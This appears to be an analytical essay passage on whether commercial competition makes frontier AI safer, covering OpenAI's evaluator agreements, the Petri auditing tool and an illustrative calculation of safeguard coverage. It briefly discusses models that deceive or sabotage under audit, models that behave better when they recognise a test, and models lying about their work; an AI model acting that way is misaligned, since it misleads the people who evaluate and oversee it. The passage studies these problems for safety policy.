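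Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI presented them as support for its White House Accord commitments and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention that promise. OpenAI also faced legal pressure from California, which sued it in the same week, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts, so the lawsuit can't have started the negotiations, but executives may have expected legal trouble after the summer's incidents.

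OpenAI's response resembles the behaviour in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, in which people gave somewhat less than they expected others to give. When one developer raises its standard, partial matching still makes the industry safer than before. Partial matching becomes a problem if the leader reduces its efforts to the follower's level, but there is no sign that Anthropic has cut METR's access in response to OpenAI's narrower terms. None of these arrangements has lasted long enough to show whether the companies will keep them after an embarrassing report.

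### Can competition make AI safer?

Rinehart argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that competition to release new models also gives companies a strong reason to build better safety tools. His main example is Petri, an AI auditor that holds long, realistic conversations with a model and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or help with misuse. A second AI model scores the results, which gives developers a measure they can try to improve. Rinehart reports that misalignment fell substantially during 2025 and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made progress.

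This trend is encouraging, but competition may not have caused it. Companies might have built the same tools without rivals, since a model that misbehaves is less useful to its developer. The scores may also overstate the improvement if models behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Rinehart himself warns that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

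Competition is most likely to improve the kinds of safety that customers can see. A business soon notices if a model lies about its work or deletes the wrong files, and can switch to a competitor. It is much less likely to notice poor protection of the model's weights or a gap in the safeguards against biological weapons. Many capability thresholds are supposed to trigger these less visible kinds of protection.

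Companies can also be slow to match each other's improvements. Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the launch of Claude Opus 4, notes that other leading companies released their own versions of Anthropic's policy, but that these remained voluntary. Anthropic's "general upleveling" commitment would help it match other companies' improvements faster, though it requires Anthropic only to make a significant effort.

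The more serious objection is that the least careful developer may not respond at all. Rinehart's account allows for this, since he calls xAI "a different story altogether". Suppose five developers sell similar models, four with safeguards that stop 90% of dangerous requests and one with safeguards that stop 60%. If competition pushes the four careful developers up to 99%, the industry average rises from 84% to about 91%. An attacker with access to all five models will still choose the fifth, where 40% of dangerous requests get through. The improvement reduces accidents among the careful companies' users, but it may do almost nothing to prevent misuse.

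This is also a problem for the view of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the industry as a whole doesn't need to slow down. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports him, because it shows that a company can hold back a model without waiting for its competitors. But one company's restraint doesn't bind the others, and that company loses more by holding back if they use the time to catch up.

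Staff at AI companies have described competitive pressure in the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Their testimony deserves some weight because they see decisions that outsiders don't. But people who sign such a letter are probably more worried than their colleagues, and general pressure doesn't show that a developer responded to a particular crossing.
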